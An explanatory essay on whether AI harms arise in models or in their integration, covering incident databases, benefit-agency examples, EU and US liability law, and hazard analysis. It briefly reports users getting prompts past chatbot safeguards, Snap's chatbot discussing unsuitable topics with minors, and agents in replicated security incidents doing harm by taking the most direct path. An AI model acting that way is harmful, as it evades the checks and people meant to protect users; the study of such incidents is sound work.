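| Attack | A cyberattack makes a system do harm. | Users write prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. |
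| AI failure | A system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output. | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care. |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system don't notice or overrule its mistakes. | Reviewers accept a voice-recognition program's false accusations of cheating. |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm as a side effect of its setting. | A scheduling tool gives café staff unpredictable hours. |

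CSET hadn't chosen the original incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half. Hoffmann therefore checked the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, the available information didn't show whether someone had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one.

Some of the other 111 incidents involved systems that did exactly what their makers wanted, so we can't conclude that all 111 began outside the model. Not all 89 AI failures began in a model, because the category covers any malfunction of the system, such as the lost unit on the hospital ward. Hoffmann also allowed several mechanisms per incident, so some of the 89 may involve poor oversight as well.

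The Arkansas case shows how broad the category is. The state used an algorithm to turn answers to a health questionnaire into hours of care. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing incorrect results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Better oversight might have limited the harm, but the calculation itself was wrong.

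In the voice-recognition case, the testing organisation ETS ran an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. It used software to look for the same voice on several recordings, which would suggest that someone was sitting the test for other people. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings, which gave the reviewers a clear sign that something was wrong. They still declared more than half of the flagged results invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

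A flag that common carries almost no information. By Bayes' rule,

P(cheated | flagged) = P(flagged | cheated) × P(cheated) / P(flagged) ≤ P(cheated) / 0.97

Even if the software caught every cheat, a flag could raise the probability that someone had cheated by a factor of only about 1.03, for example from 10% to 10.3%. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the software too much and anchored their judgements on its answer. Such biases are hard to see in a single decision, but checking the overall numbers would have exposed the problem.

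Supervisors can also have reasons not to overrule a system. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients in chronic pain struggle to get medication they need.

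Integration harm can occur even when the system works as designed and its supervisors make no mistakes. Starbucks used a tool that assigned shifts according to predicted customer traffic. Staff schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that staff couldn't plan their finances. A rule requiring two weeks' notice might have helped them, though a perfect traffic forecast wouldn't have. If Starbucks should have foreseen the problem, this is also an integration failure on the narrow reading.

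The two categories don't always coincide. Hoffmann also counts Amazon's search and recommendation algorithms, which promoted products containing vaccine misinformation in the normal course of promoting popular and relevant products. On the narrow reading, the fault lies mainly in the objective, as it did for the model that sent delivery vans past a school.

### Two counts from news reports

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or might plausibly have done so. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor, which groups news reports. Two researchers coded each incident independently and settled their disagreements. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

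They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to human, organisational or contextual failures in deployment, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour or other technical failures, and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. The most common single cause, with 398 incidents, was using a system in a way that violated the norms of its setting. One example is Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

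Assigning one cause to a failure can hide the others. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a failure of the model's reliability, but they also observe that the error was ordinary and became serious because nobody had to confirm the detection before armed officers responded. Conversely, they coded the failure of Snap's chatbot as a deployment failure, although a model that avoided harmful topics with children would have prevented it.

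The researchers treat their findings about causes as provisional. Before they settled disagreements, their agreement on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. The broad split may be more reliable than this score suggests, because the coders had most trouble separating violated norms from broken regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one of the four groups, so confusing the two doesn't change the group totals.

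*Whose Risks Count?*, which draws on an overlapping set of databases, gives very different figures. It compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. For 1,894 of its 1,901 incidents, it attributes the harm to the system's capabilities (58%), people's interaction with it (25%) or its wider effects on society (17%). A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels, and a smaller model relabelled a sample. The two models' agreement on where the harm arose was 0.73 to 0.80 on a similar scale.

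Differences in categories and selection could explain why children's incidents appear to begin outside the model far more often than other incidents do. "Capabilities" is a broader category than Jiao and colleagues' technical failures, and the 1,901 incidents all involve companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Five companies, including Tesla and Alphabet, account for 76% of them. Misuse and malicious actors make up 43% of the 9,001 incidents the researchers started with but only 8% of those they kept, partly because many misuse reports include no company name. The share of incidents about the safety and failures of AI systems rose from 13% to 30%.

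### Three counts from engineers' records

Engineers record many faults that newspapers never report. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined problems that people reported while running or adapting the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families of freely downloadable language models. They started with 5,302 reports on the software platform GitHub and kept 705 that described a confirmed failure. Two researchers independently judged the cause of each.

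| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure, such as incompatible software libraries | 320 |
| The user's configuration or commands | 181 |
| Defects in the software, including the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments for the model | 101 |
| Data and input, mostly problems with storing the model's numbers at lower precision | 83 |
| Unknown | 20 |

The paper gives 45.7% as the share of failures from environment and infrastructure, though 320 of 705 is 45.4%. Environment, infrastructure and configuration together account for 71%. Adding software and data faults raises the share outside the model to 97%, but some of these faults are hard to classify as inside or outside it. For example, reducing the precision of a model's numbers changes the function it computes, so one could call the result either a faulty model or a good model stored badly.

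Crashes accounted for 61% of the reports. In 239 others, the program ran but didn't work properly, usually producing garbled, repetitive or otherwise poor text. The researchers traced 139 of these cases to the environment or configuration and another 41 to the tokenizer, though a user might easily blame the model. In one case, the output was malformed because an updated tokenizer no longer worked with the program that ran the model.

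This doesn't show that language models rarely make mistakes. The researchers had no category for failures caused by a model that runs correctly but has learned something false, and someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot is unlikely to file a bug report.

The same gap affects a count from Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a service that runs trained models for customers. They attributed 94 to the inference engine (the program that loads a model and executes requests), 31 to infrastructure, 25 to the model's configuration and 6 to operations. Five engineers labelled the incidents, and when an incident had several causes, they chose the one that appeared first in its summary.

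About 74% of the incidents produced a general server error, so the customer got no answer rather than a wrong one. None of the four categories covers errors in what a model has learned, though the configuration category includes invalid weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The share of incidents that began outside the model is therefore 84% if the whole configuration category counts as part of the model, and 100% if none of it does.

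Another study at the company, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), did look for bad output. It found invalid output in 14.5% of severe incidents, and slow performance or failed deployment in the rest. That figure describes symptoms, so it doesn't show how many incidents began in a model. Records of this kind could also miss model errors, since users often have to report invalid output themselves, according to the paper. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services.

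In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) sampled 386 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source programs with a machine-learning component. They rejected 158 that weren't real bugs. Of the other 228, 109 affected the machine-learning component and 119 (52%) did not. With a sample this small, the true share that did not could plausibly be from about 46% to 59%.

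The researchers' "machine-learning component" is much larger than a model, since it includes the code that collects data, prepares inputs and trains the model. They also counted bugs elsewhere in the program that affected the component, such as a fault in a server channel that stopped a model from making predictions. Some of the 109 bugs were therefore outside the model, so 52% is the minimum share of bugs outside the model in this sample. The researchers themselves found the boundary hard to apply. When three of them first sorted the same 40 cases, their agreement was 0.45, and it reached 0.90 only after they met twice to settle the criteria.

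Morovati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machine-learning components are more prone to error than the rest of the software. They cite an estimate that these components take about 10% of development time. If that is right, the components had roughly eight times as many bugs per hour of work as the rest. The estimate comes from another source and may not fit these 40 programs, but the argument is sound, since most faults can be outside the model just because most of the system is outside it.

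### Why the shares can't be averaged

| Study | Source of cases | Unit counted | Who judged the cause | Share outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | AI Incident Database, random sample | 200 incidents of harm or near harm | One analyst at CSET | Unknown. 89 incidents involved an AI failure, but mechanisms overlap. |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Three incident databases, companies that report to the US regulator | 1,894 incidents of harm | Language models, with human checks | 42%, if "capabilities" means the model |
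| Jiao and colleagues | Three incident databases, cases involving children | 1,331 incidents of harm or plausible harm | Two researchers | 85%, or 63% without misuse |
| Morovati and colleagues | GitHub, 40 programs | 228 bugs | Three researchers | At least 52% |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | GitHub, three families of language models | 705 user-reported failures | Two researchers per case | 71% to 97% |
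| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft's internal records | 156 severe service incidents | Five engineers | 84% to 100% |

Averaging the last column would combine cases as different as injuries to children and incompatible software libraries. Bug trackers and service records don't usually show whether a fault harmed anyone, while incident databases leave out most faults that harmed nobody. The databases also differ. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD's monitor lists what it calls hazards separately from incidents.

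News coverage also distorts the shares, because journalists prefer striking cases, such as bizarre model outputs. Suppose that 500 harmful failures begin in models and 500 begin elsewhere. If journalists report one in ten of the model failures and one in fifty of the others, a database built from their reports will contain 50 model failures and 10 others. Only 17% of its cases will have begun outside the model, although the true share is half. Hoffmann thinks integration harm is probably underrepresented for this reason. Jiao and colleagues add that slow, private harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

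Even a complete list of failures would not settle how many began outside the model, because some have several causes. In the Tempe crash, correcting either the software's labels or the braking arrangements would probably have saved the pedestrian, so a researcher who must choose one cause could place the failure inside or outside the model. Jiao and colleagues chose the cause closest to the harm, while Ranganathan and colleagues chose the first cause in the summary, and these two rules will often give different answers.

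*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a standard report form that would make later counts easier to compare. The form has separate boxes for problems with the data, the model, the system and the deployment context, and a question about how the system connected to outside tools. Researchers could then count cases with a model problem, cases with a deployment problem and cases with both. But the people filling in the form would be reporting suspected causes, so the counts would still depend on how much they knew.

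In the studies in the table whose categories allowed for causes both inside and outside the technical component, researchers found many of each. A developer who tested only the model, or only its connections to the rest of the system, would therefore miss many of the recorded failures. The surrounding software deserves most of the attention when the goal is to run a language model without crashes or outages, but the table doesn't show that most harm from machine learning begins outside the model.

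These figures show even less about integration failures in the narrow sense, because "outside the model" also covers deliberate misuse and computers with too little memory. The studies also mostly didn't record whether anyone had fallen short of a standard. The closest category is Jiao and colleagues' 227 cases of broken rules or poor governance, 17% of their total. In one case, Amazon kept children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them.

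### Repeating the incidents with different models

An experiment can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a written report. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates incidents involving AI agents, each in its own simulated environment, and tests five models in them. All five models did harm in 18 of the 108 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Differences between the replications' environments and tasks explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%.

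The researchers also changed one element of an environment at a time and counted it as a cause only if that change alone reduced harm. This tests whether correcting the integration reduces harm when the model stays the same. In the replications they repeated most, the models originally did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Every model did less harm when given a note stating a relevant fact and its consequence than when given a neutral note.

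The 2% measures only how much these five models differed from one another, so the models may still be partly at fault. If all five share a weakness, replacing one with another changes little, and the variation appears to come from the environments that expose it. The study did find one such weakness, a tendency for the agents to take the most direct path they knew. A developer could try to change this tendency by training the model, and an integrator could make it harmless by blocking the path.

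## Does a failure have to be unintended, and who judges the harm?

Some of the incidents in those counts involve harm that the developers wanted, as with the apps that make fake nude images. Both the wide and the narrow readings of "failure" exclude these incidents because they require the harm to be unintended. That requirement is contentious because if a failure is a departure from what someone intended, the people who build and own a system largely decide which of its harms count. The difficulty is greatest when an owner doesn't want a harm but expects and accepts it.

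### A benefits agency that accepted its errors

Suppose a public agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 households a year, and 2,000 of them aren't entitled to it. The agency buys a model that uses payroll and bank records to estimate how likely each household is to have undeclared income. If the score exceeds a threshold, software suspends the payments, and the household must appeal to get them back. In tests, the model flags 90% of households that aren't entitled to the benefit and 1% of those that are. The head of the agency reads the test report, decides 1% is acceptable and signs the contract.

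| | Not entitled | Entitled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments suspended | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Payments continue | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |

In its first year the system performs exactly as it did in the tests. The supplier can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.8%, although a system that never suspended anyone would reach 98%. About 35% of the suspensions are wrong, and some of the 980 wrongly suspended households fall behind with their rent and lose their homes. A clerk could have checked each flagged household before the suspension for about €40, or €111,200 in total. If each correct suspension saves €3,000, the checks would have cost about 2% of the savings.

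Nobody at the agency wanted to cut off entitled households, but everyone who read the test report knew it would happen. One of the 2016 definitions requires an accident to be "unexpected", so these 980 suspensions are not accidents under that definition.

### Safety without the maker's intent

Khlaaf argues that a system's safety doesn't depend on whether the agency intended the harm. Some AI researchers equate safety with "value alignment", which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes this as a system requirement, like the rule that an automated car must take the right lane for a turn, because it expresses what people want the system to do. Meeting it therefore can't show that the system is safe.

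The agency set one system requirement, to find at least 90% of the households that weren't entitled to benefit, and the system met it. The agency set no safety requirement, such as a rule that the software must not suspend payments until a clerk has confirmed the undeclared income.

An alignment researcher could object that "human values" include those of the 980 households, so a system that cuts them off isn't aligned. That would bring the two sides closer, but Khlaaf's point is partly about procedure. Even if the designers mean well, someone still has to search for hazards they didn't think of.

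Khlaaf also distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Safety analysts can still include attacks, because a threat from an attacker can count as one kind of hazard. If a fraudster altered the payroll records and a family lost its benefit, they could analyze the case even though the fraudster acted deliberately.

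This approach allows some risk of harm. Safety engineers set a tolerable level of risk for each hazard and design safeguards to meet it, though Khlaaf admits that this level is hard to determine for machine learning. On Khlaaf's example scale, "consequential error to many individuals" is of critical severity, and one case in a hundred falls in the "occasional" band of likelihood. The agency's 1% might still be tolerable, but the agency would have to justify that combination of severity and likelihood, and couldn't cite its own 1% target as evidence of safety.

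### What the designer's view leaves out

Raji and Dobbe object to defining accidents in terms of the designer's intent because this hides the engineers' everyday work and the people a system affects. They took three research problems from the 2016 paper and looked for a real case of each.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of objectives that are difficult to check with a cancer-treatment adviser that used IBM's Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe argue that such a system couldn't keep up with changes in medical practice. In 2018, regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation after trials with only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their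 guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases would not have changed the system's recommendations. When the project closed, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

The problems here were the choice of data and the plan for keeping the tool up to date. Raji and Dobbe count both as engineering practice, along with specification, validation, integration and maintenance. The objection is partly unfair to the 2016 paper, whose introduction mentions implementation errors, though only those related to machine learning. The case also fits the harm condition poorly, because no doctor used the tool and the main loss was money.

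Raji and Dobbe's second objection is to the "assumption of benevolent designer intent". Netflix ran a public contest to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued because the contest exposed their private viewing records. Netflix benefited from better recommendations, but its subscribers bore the privacy risk. Raji and Dobbe note that American law protects video records unusually well, and they doubt that the company would have compromised without that protection. Pursuing the designer's goal created the danger, so measuring the result against that goal would not reveal the problem.

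Raji and Dobbe would also count harm done in making a model, such as poor pay for the people who label its training data. Those harms are real, but neither reading of "failure" covers them, because they are not behaviour of the finished system. Raji and Dobbe chose their three cases to illustrate three problems, so the cases show that a definition based on the designer's intent can miss important causes, but not how often it does.

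The housing agency is an example of both of Raji and Dobbe's concerns. Its engineers never considered what happens to a family between a suspension and a successful appeal, and no tenant had any say in the 1%. Raji and Dobbe want a broad range of affected people to help decide a system's safety requirements, instead of a small group of developers.

### Systems that never worked

Describing failure as a departure from the maker's intent suggests that a system normally does what its maker wanted. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many systems on the market don't work at all, and that even critics of AI tend to overlook this. They started with more than 800 cases in a public database that journalists help compile. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly done harm, and sorted them by cause.

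| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The outcome has no plausible link to the data, or the necessary data don't exist. | Researchers claim to predict criminality from a person's face. |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out a safety feature. | Idaho sets limits on disability assistance with a formula based on a third of its records, because the rest contain errors. |
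| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in unplanned ways. | Las Vegas police use unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches. |
| Communication failures | Sellers invent, exaggerate or misdescribe what the system can do. | Amazon promotes face recognition with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then says that police should use 95% or 99%. |

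Raji and colleagues don't report how many cases fall into each group, so the table doesn't show which causes are most common. They also focused on the technology and left out wider organisational causes.

The test of correcting the model and the integration separately does not cover impossible tasks. If nothing in a photograph of a face predicts crime, a better model, a better threshold or more careful operators would not help, so the remedy is to avoid building the system.

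Missing safety features, by contrast, are often integration failures on the narrow reading. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could switch off by waving at it. Nest recalled it in 2014 after finding that the sensor could switch the alarm off by accident. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, and the same error would hardly matter in a lamp. The danger came from letting the sensor switch off an alarm without a safeguard against mistakes.

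Raji and colleagues found it hard to define what it means for a system to work. It could mean that the system is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It could mean that the system does what its seller claims, but the seller may have promised too little to solve the problem. Or it could mean that the system meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but then almost every ethical objection to AI would count as a failure to work. The agency's software meets the first two definitions but not the third.

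Real benefits systems have caused worse harm than the invented one. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear his name. In Idaho, the right to appeal was a weak safeguard because the officials who heard appeals considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the formula's results.

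### When the organisation already knew

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that in many famous disasters, people inside the organisation knew about the hazard and the organisation didn't act. They identify six recurring problems: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth more than caution, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

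Silicon Valley Bank responded to a warning by changing the assumptions in its risk model. Its risk department had run a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Nobody at the bank wanted it to collapse, but it is hard to call the harm simply "unintended" because the bank's own test had pointed to it.

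Sometimes no single person makes such a choice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described a "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a degraded state because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Staff at the housing agency might be shocked by 980 wrongful suspensions in the first year but see them as routine by the fifth.

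Kroll and colleagues compare safety with the way internet companies manage reliability. A company may give a service an "error budget", an amount of failure it will tolerate. With a target of 99.9% availability, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If engineers exceed the budget, they can delay new features. This approach works well when failures also hurt the company, since customers leave an unreliable service. Kroll and colleagues point out that reliability engineers aim for the right amount of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether.

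The agency's 1% is a kind of error budget, but the households bear the errors. Because the agency keeps the savings, it has little reason to lower the figure unless a court, a regulator or voters make it.

Adding a clerk to check each case could help, but it could also give the agency someone to blame. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly control. Their examples include the operator in the Tempe crash, who was charged with negligent homicide. If the agency gave its clerk 30 seconds per household, most wrongful suspensions would probably still go through, and the records would show that a clerk had approved them.

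Kroll and colleagues chose their examples because each ended in disaster. The researchers don't compare these cases with organisations that also hurried and suppressed bad news but had no disaster, so they can't say how much each habit raises the risk. The examples do show that harm can be unintended even when an organisation had every opportunity to prevent it.

### Why intent still matters

Intent matters because it affects the remedy. Four versions of the agency's story all end with entitled households losing their payments:

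| What happens | Who wanted or expected it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll feed breaks, and wrongful suspensions rise from 980 to 3,920. | Nobody | Repairing the feed |
| A clerk raises the scores of tenants the clerk dislikes. | The clerk wanted it. | Restricting access to the scores and disciplining the clerk |
| The software wrongly suspends 980 households, as the tests predicted. | The agency expected and accepted it. | Checking before suspending, or raising the threshold |
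| A minister chooses the software because wrongful suspensions save money. | The minister wanted it. | A court ruling or an election |

If engineers treated the third case like the first, they would search the code for a fault and find none. In the fourth case, a better model would defeat the minister's purpose, so the minister wouldn't buy it.

A definition that mentions only harm also covers too much. The 1,800 households that the agency correctly suspends lose income too, and some may lose their homes. Most people would not call this a failure of the software, because the agency is entitled to stop paying them. Safety engineers handle this by listing in advance the losses that a system must not cause. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, so the definition still requires judgement even if it leaves out the designer's intent.

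The dispute narrows if we distinguish aiming at a harm from expecting it. The earlier requirement that nobody responsible for building or running the system intended the harm can be taken to mean just that nobody aimed at it. Then the 980 suspensions are failures on the wide reading, even though the agency expected every one of them. They are also integration failures on the narrow reading if the agency should have had a clerk check each case, because the model's error rate was as stated and the agency connected the model directly to people's income. The minister's scheme still isn't a failure on either reading, because the tool was built to harm.

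This solution is weak because an outsider often can't tell what an owner intended. According to Raji and colleagues, public agencies can use AI systems as "smokescreens" for unpopular policies. They cite Indiana, where a governor persisted with an automated welfare system, under a $1.4 billion contract, that led to a 54% increase in denied applications. The figures alone don't show whether anyone wanted the denials. An investigator would therefore do better to record the harm first and consider intent when choosing a remedy. If owners could keep a case out of the records by saying they had accepted the risk, the worst decisions would be the least likely to be recorded.

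### Who decides how much error is acceptable

Whether the agency should have checked each case depends on whose losses count. If a clerk's check always reveals the truth, checking all 2,780 flagged households prevents 980 wrongful suspensions. Let *L* be the average cost of a wrongful suspension to a household. The checks are worth their price if

980 × *L* > 2,780 × €40

which is true when *L* is more than about €113. A few weeks without housing benefit would cost most families far more than that. But the loss doesn't appear in the agency's accounts, where *L* is close to zero, so by its own figures the agency was right to skip the checks.

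People may also disagree about errors because they experience them differently. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and most are far less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues report that earlier studies judged this error acceptable, and that the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021. Black engineers did much of the work that led to the alert.

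In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) suggest asking how the members of any branch of AI reach agreement and whom they include. Companies often leave out the people with most to lose. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry which found that consultation usually began late, mostly sought commercially useful opinions, and rarely involved affected people who weren't users. The agency's tenants are affected by its software, but only its staff use it.

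Consultation can work better than this. ORES is a set of models that Wikipedia uses. The site's volunteers could audit early versions, adjust the settings and relabel the training data, and they resolved many errors and biases. But Wikipedia had organised the whole project around their participation. An agency that asks its tenants for their opinion after signing the contract is unlikely to get the same benefit.

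### Which conditions the law keeps

Lawmakers have had to answer both questions, at least for some purposes. The table compares three texts. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and Directive 2024/2853 is its new law on defective products.

| | Does intent matter? | What harm counts? | Who answers if a sound model was integrated badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OECD's "AI incident" | No | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment | Nobody, because the definition is for recording events |
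| The AI Act's "serious incident" | No | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | The system's provider, who must report it. An integrator can become the provider. |
| Directive 2024/2853 | No | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data | The manufacturer of the finished product |

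None of the three requires the harm to be unintended, so they are closer to Khlaaf than to the 2016 paper. The AI Act's definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", which suggests a system can cause a serious incident while working as designed. The agency's suspensions might count as serious incidents if they made someone seriously ill, or if they fell mainly on one ethnic group and so broke the rules against discrimination.

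Intent does matter in another part of the AI Act. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, among other changes, banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company breaks it by selling a system whose intended purpose is to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so making one by accident doesn't count.

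### Who answers for the integration under the AI Act

The AI Act gives most duties to a system's provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives essential public benefits.

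Suppose the supplier sold its model only to estimate household income for housing surveys, and the agency itself connected it to payment suspensions. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use, substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or sells one under its own name. The agency would then be responsible for the system as if it had built it.

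Under the amended rules, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This is much of the information that engineers told Lewis and colleagues they were missing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency would then have all the responsibility without any right to the supplier's help.

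Under European Union rules, a company that builds a high-risk system from parts supplied by others must agree in writing with those suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Union has also made failing to cooperate or to sign such agreements punishable by fines.

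The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the agency started its system in early 2027 and never changed it, about 2,600 more entitled households could lose their payments between December 2027 and August 2030.

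The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had appeared. The narrow reading of "failure" has the same problem, because showing that someone integrated a model wrongly requires a standard. Until the other standards appear, a court or regulator will often have to decide what a careful integrator would have done.

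### Who pays when a sound model does damage

Directive 2024/2853 covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or intended the harm.

Suppose a company buys the model for the hospital ward's warning system, writes the data feed that drops the unit of measurement, and sells the whole system to the hospital. A patient suffers organ damage because no warning appears. The company is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. It could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the system, but the feed was faulty from the first day, although it caused no trouble for two years. The model's supplier isn't liable, because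 the model wasn't defective.

If the model had also been defective and had made the system unsafe, the patient could have claimed the full amount from either company. The supplier would still have a defence if it could show that the problem came from the design of the finished system or from the instructions of the company that built that system. This is close to the narrow reading's division between model and integration, except that the patient doesn't have to decide which was at fault, because the companies can settle that between themselves afterwards.

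The directive would do little for the 980 households because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as missed payments. To recover the money, they would have to appeal or bring a claim against the agency under other laws.

American law requires proof of intent for some claims but not others, as Raji and colleagues describe. Fraud requires a knowing or intentional misrepresentation. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against misleading claims without showing that anyone meant to deceive. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they never bought or used it. But in 2022 Raji and colleagues could find no case in which defective software had led to a product-liability verdict. One reason is that courts had not settled whether software is a "product". Another is that testing can't guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, which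 makes it hard to determine how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues argue that courts needn't answer that question for systems that can't perform their basic function, since nobody should have sold them.

Buyers have another remedy. If a seller knows what a customer needs a product for, and the customer relies on the seller's judgement, American law generally implies a promise that the product is suitable for that use. If an American agency had bought the benefits software on that basis and found it unfit, it might have recovered roughly what it paid, but the families whose payments it had stopped would not have received that money.

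## How do safety engineers trace a hazard to the model or to its integration?

A court that asks what a careful integrator would have done can look at how safety engineers search for hazards before a system goes into use. With some methods, engineers start from the parts and work out what would happen if each one failed. With others, they start from the hazard and work back to its causes. The choice of method matters because bad integration can cause harm even when no part fails.

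### Working upward from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) describe it in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, starts from a description of the design. For each part, analysts list the ways it could fail, the causes and the effect on the system. They then score how severe the effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. An invented analysis of the hospital ward's warning system, with scores from 1 to 10, might begin like this:

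| Part | Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | It stops sending results. | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Model | It gives a low score to a patient who is getting worse. | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 |
| Screen | It goes dark. | 9 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The hospital would reasonably work on the model first. But the table has no row for the laboratory's change from milligrams to millimoles, in which every part met its own specification. An analyst who thought of units could add a row, but the method doesn't prompt analysts to consider them, because each row covers only one part. The table also leaves out the screen's location in a corridor, since a badly placed screen still displays every warning.

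A model's accurate output can also create a hazard. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, summarises a paper by Smith, Denney and Pai that classifies the ways a learned component can put a system into a hazardous state, including ways that involve no error. In one example, a self-driving car finds its position from lane markings. Some of the markings are missing, so the car aligns itself accurately with others and ends up in the wrong lane. In another, an aircraft's software learns that turning left usually avoids a collision. But convention requires two aircraft meeting head-on to both turn right, so a left turn could take the aircraft into the path of one whose pilot follows the convention.

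### Working downward from the hazard

To build a fault tree, analysts start from the hazard and ask which events could cause it. They join these events with "and" if all must occur, or with "or" if any one is enough. They then break each event down until they reach basic events whose probabilities they can estimate.

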